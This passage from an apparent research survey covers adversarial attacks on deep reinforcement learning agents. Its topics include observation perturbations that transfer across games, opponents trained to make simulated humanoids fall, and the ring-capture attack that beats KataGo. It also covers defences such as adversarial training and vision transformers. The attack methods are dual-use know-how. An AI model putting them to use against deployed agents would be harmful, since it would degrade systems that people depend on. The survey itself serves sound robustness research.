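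Even if the cause is something the agents learned, it may not be specific to games. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that perturbations developed on paintings, comics or medical images fool ImageNet classifiers. All of these pictures contain edges and textures, so the networks may share general visual features, or the weakness may come from their common design. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz still places the shared directions in the training environment but also describes them as a sign that policies learn an approximately linear structure. The linear description fits the evidence better, since the linear example produces both a fixed harmful direction and a steady drift towards one action.

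### Beyond Atari

No other group seems to have published a replication of the cross-game test, though later studies are relevant to parts of it. Tekgul and Marchal's fixed perturbations also lowered the return on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, but they needed a budget of about 0.2 to work well. This may be partly because the attack lowered the agent's estimate of the state's value, which doesn't always make the agent choose a worse action.

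A fixed perturbation may be less effective against an agent with memory. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which combines each image with a running internal state. They collected 600 harmful perturbations from one agent, extracted the 32 main directions out of 12,288, and recombined them on every frame. With a perturbation budget of 24/255, the attack lowered a simulated walker's reward by 26.1 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for 32 random directions. In Pong, it lowered the score from 21 to 3, while a single fixed perturbation lowered it only to 18, an impact of 0.07 on Korkmaz's scale. The agents still had a small set of directions that remained sensitive from frame to frame, but the attacker had to keep adjusting how they were combined. Each average comes from only five episodes.

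Other work has tested transfer between agents on one task. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) computes universal perturbations for robot policies that imitate demonstrations and tests them on separately trained policies of the same type. *ARB4WM* (2026) transfers perturbations between Dreamer-family agents trained to steer a simulated arm to a target. It reports average drops of about 0.76 when the perturbations come from one agent and 0.55 when they come from another. These drops are measured from the maximum score of 1,000 rather than from the agents' scores without an attack, so the perturbations caused only part of them. The difference between the two sources still suggests that what transfers depends on the agent as well as the task.

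The most direct evidence of a weakness shared between tasks is that a defence learned on one set of tasks can protect policies for others. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) took robot policies that follow written instructions, trained one of them to resist an attack on its two cameras, and added the resulting change in weights to policies for other sets of tasks. Success under attack rose from 22.2 to 87.2 per cent on one set and from 10.0 to 68.6 per cent on another, without adversarial training on those tasks. This presumably works only when the policies start from the same pretrained network, so the shared weakness may come from that network and not from the tasks.

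## Opponents trained to defeat a game-playing agent

Directly altering an agent's observations requires access to its camera feed or to the numbers inside its program, which a rival driver or trader rarely has. But a rival can still influence what the agent observes through its own actions. An adversarial policy is the strategy of an opponent trained to defeat one particular agent, called the victim, using only legal moves.

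In a two-player game, the next state depends on the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim's policy π is fixed, as it usually is once a system is in use, the attacker faces the transition probabilities

T′(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π(b|s) T(s′|s, a, b).

As with the learned adversaries that alter observations, this leaves the attacker with an ordinary MDP. The attacker can solve it with reinforcement learning by playing many games against the victim, and it can take any action the rules of the game allow.

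### Humanoids that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs for at least 680 million time steps. Each robot observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker from scratch for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's training. The new blocker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for anything else.

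The new blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's observations of the blocker's joint positions at typical starting values. Against the ordinary blocker, the runner's losses rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99 per cent of games. The adversary's body was still on the track, so it had been winning through what the runner observed and not by getting in the way. Seeing the adversary made the runner perform worse, whereas extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average.

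Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause the failure. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the two sumo games, though they won 30 to 50 per cent in a penalty shoot-out. Similarly, image classifiers are less easily fooled by random noise than by adversarial changes. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activations of the victims' networks in normal games. Under this model, the victims' activations were least probable against the adversaries and only slightly more probable against random opponents.

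The attack's success depended on the victim and the type of robot. In humanoid sumo a fall loses the match, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of the victim's observed values that the adversary controls, which is 15 in that version and 24 in the humanoid one. The comparison is weak evidence for this explanation, since a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

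Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost the ability to beat the ordinary blocker, and one trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker somewhat more often than before. When the researchers repeated the attack on these runners, new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, but they won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Because they were physically obstructing the runner, the training may have removed some of its confusion even though it didn't make the runner hard to beat.

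### A ring of stones

These humanoids were not especially good at their games, so it was unclear whether a stronger agent would have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

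KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions and exploring promising lines further. The number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move, measures how much it searches. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

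Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network on any position, but not reading its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong program, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

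The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the game end while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the protected program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training.

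The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo could usually save the group if it reacted in time, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against the unprotected program.

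| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. This roughly 2,400-fold increase in search helped, but it lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 points, to 72 per cent. With 50 games, that figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, and it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. Apparently the network misjudges the ring so consistently that searching further with the same judgements corrects the error only slowly.

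The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly in a game published on the project's website under *Human games*. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. The adversary made its predictions as if it were playing KataGo, so the game slightly understates its strength against a person.

### Winning by hand

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak would normally win no games, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's.

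People used the attack against other programs far more successfully than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, an author of the study and an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program unconnected with the researchers. He won even after giving it nine stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

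Unlike an FGSM change to a photograph, which a person can't compute by hand, the ring is a general idea that someone can understand and adapt to a new opponent. Its transfer therefore doesn't depend on two networks having similar gradients.

### Inside the network

To see where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone. KataGo's stones formed a closed ring in one position and a broken ring in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, they differed sharply in a few channels, each of which holds one value per point of the board.

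They then gave the closed ring to a later version of KataGo that had trained on such positions. Its activations differed from the original network's in the same few channels that had changed when the ring was broken, and in a similar way. The training seems to have altered how the network processes rings specifically. This links the channels to the weakness but doesn't prove that they cause it. A stronger test would be to change only those channels during a game and see whether KataGo then rescues its group.

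### Three defences for Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000, again by capturing rings.

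Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would work. Go should be a favourable case for defence because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has few options at each turn, and playing well in general doesn't conflict with resisting a particular attacker, whereas accuracy and robustness can conflict in an image classifier. They wanted a program that avoids mistakes a person wouldn't make and that no adversary trained with little compute can reliably beat. The table shows the results for three defences.

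| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or defended program's visits | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
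| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78 |

The first defence was to continue Wu's training on attack positions. The December 2023 version still lost 65 per cent of games to a new ring attack. Wu added positions from that attack to the training in February 2024, but another adversary, which favours a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent of games against the May version even at 65,536 visits.

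The December version also had a weakness that did not involve a ring. It would needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one back. The rules forbade that recapture because it would have repeated an earlier board position, and without it, one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves illegal under this rule. This "gift attack" was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

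For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, provided it searched at least a little. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 42 per cent of games to the last adversary, which it had not trained against. The team separately trained another adversary, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program. This adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. How well search protects a program therefore depends on the attack, and results at one level of search are a poor guide to results at another.

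Every adversary in the nine rounds captured rings. The rings differed in size, position on the board and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a person defending against the attack. The program seems to have learned about the particular rings in its training games rather than the general fact that a closed ring can be captured. Nine rounds may have been too few for it to learn that fact, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

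The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. For example, the rule might pass a count of empty spaces from stone to stone and, if the stones form a ring, count the same spaces more than once. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary retrained against it. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

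Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, withdrew an earlier suggestion that convolution was to blame and proposed that the attacks delay the collapse beyond what the network can foresee. If so, search should help, and it does, but people see the danger without calculating thousands of positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have a reason to explore rings. Training a program of similar strength against a varied population of opponents would test this. If new adversaries still won with rings, the cause would more likely be a weakness of deep networks in general.

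### Are these adversarial examples?

Gleave and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The original definition covers only slightly altered versions of inputs that the network gets right. A ring position doesn't fit that definition because the attacker builds it over many moves, there is no unaltered version, and the program receives the board exactly as it is. Measuring the size of a change with a norm wouldn't help much anyway, because one stone can rightly change who is winning.

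Lan and colleagues published an attack in 2022 that is closer to the original sense of "adversarial example". They added two moves to a position, which hardly changed KataGo's estimate of its chances when it searched with 800 visits but made it play badly with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record attributes to KataGo a poor move it would not have chosen, and that an attacker who could dictate its moves could make it resign.

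An attacker can also try to keep changes small while making only legal moves. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Tian and colleagues trained opponents with an added reward,

−(change in the victim's next observation) + (change in the victim's next action),

which applies in states where a poor action by the victim would be especially costly. This reward comes close to the definition of brittleness, with the change in the observation as a price instead of a fixed budget. A language model writes the rest of the reward to suit the victim, for example with a bonus for unbalancing a sumo robot. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods.

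Ring positions resemble adversarial examples in some ways. People easily find the correct answer, the network is confidently wrong, and ordinary use had not exposed the fault. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. But the failure looks more like a shortcut than like sensitivity to a faint pattern, since the network judges groups well in normal games and fails on a shape that those games seldom contain. The linear explanation, in which thousands of tiny changes add up, hardly applies to a board where the smallest change is a whole stone. The fallen humanoids are a closer match, because the harm they do depends on the exact values the victim observes, and an opponent that moves randomly or stays limp does hardly any.

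### Go since 2024, and other games

There seems to be no later published test of a Go defence. KataGo has continued to train, so published results don't show how well its current version resists a newly trained adversary. Adam Gleave told Scientific American that he had struggled with whether programs that people can beat this way should still count as superhuman.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after starting each game with two extra stones, The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says the extra stones were worth about 18 points and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Both newspapers describe orthodox play, with a long standard opening, careful attention to territory and a fight in the centre. Shin said he still couldn't be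 confident of beating KataGo regularly with a two-stone advantage. Pelrine had given KataGo nine stones and won. The versions and settings differed, but the contrast suggests that exploiting a known blind spot can help a player much more than even exceptional skill.

Most of these games are zero-sum, so an adversary can lower the victim's reward only by winning. In a game with shared gains, it can also do so by not cooperating. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that an ordinary adversary in a coin-collecting game collected no coins, which left every victim with a reward of zero and revealed nothing about the victims' mistakes. The paper's method prevents this sabotage and found genuine weaknesses, such as one victim's reliance on the two agents passing each other clockwise.

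The attacker does not have to be a player in the victim's contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no side. They report that the bystanders cut victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two simulated driving tasks. However, the bystanders are rewarded for damaging and delaying the victim, and a car that blocks the road delays even a robust driver. Repeating the humanoid test, with the bystander hidden from the victim's observations but still on the road, would show how much of the harm comes from confusing the victim rather than from blocking its way.

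An attacker who can change the rules has still more power. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play in a small version of poker. The agents' average result was −0.98 when actions were removed at random, −1.71 when the adversary saw only public information, and −2.30 when it also saw the private cards. These agents face a different game from the one they learned, so any player would suffer part of the loss.

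Training a new opponent for each victim takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less demanding method, MADRID, which searches directly for settings in which a team of agents fails, without using gradients or training an adversary. It can expose mistakes quickly, but a setting it finds is a threat only if a real opponent could create it.
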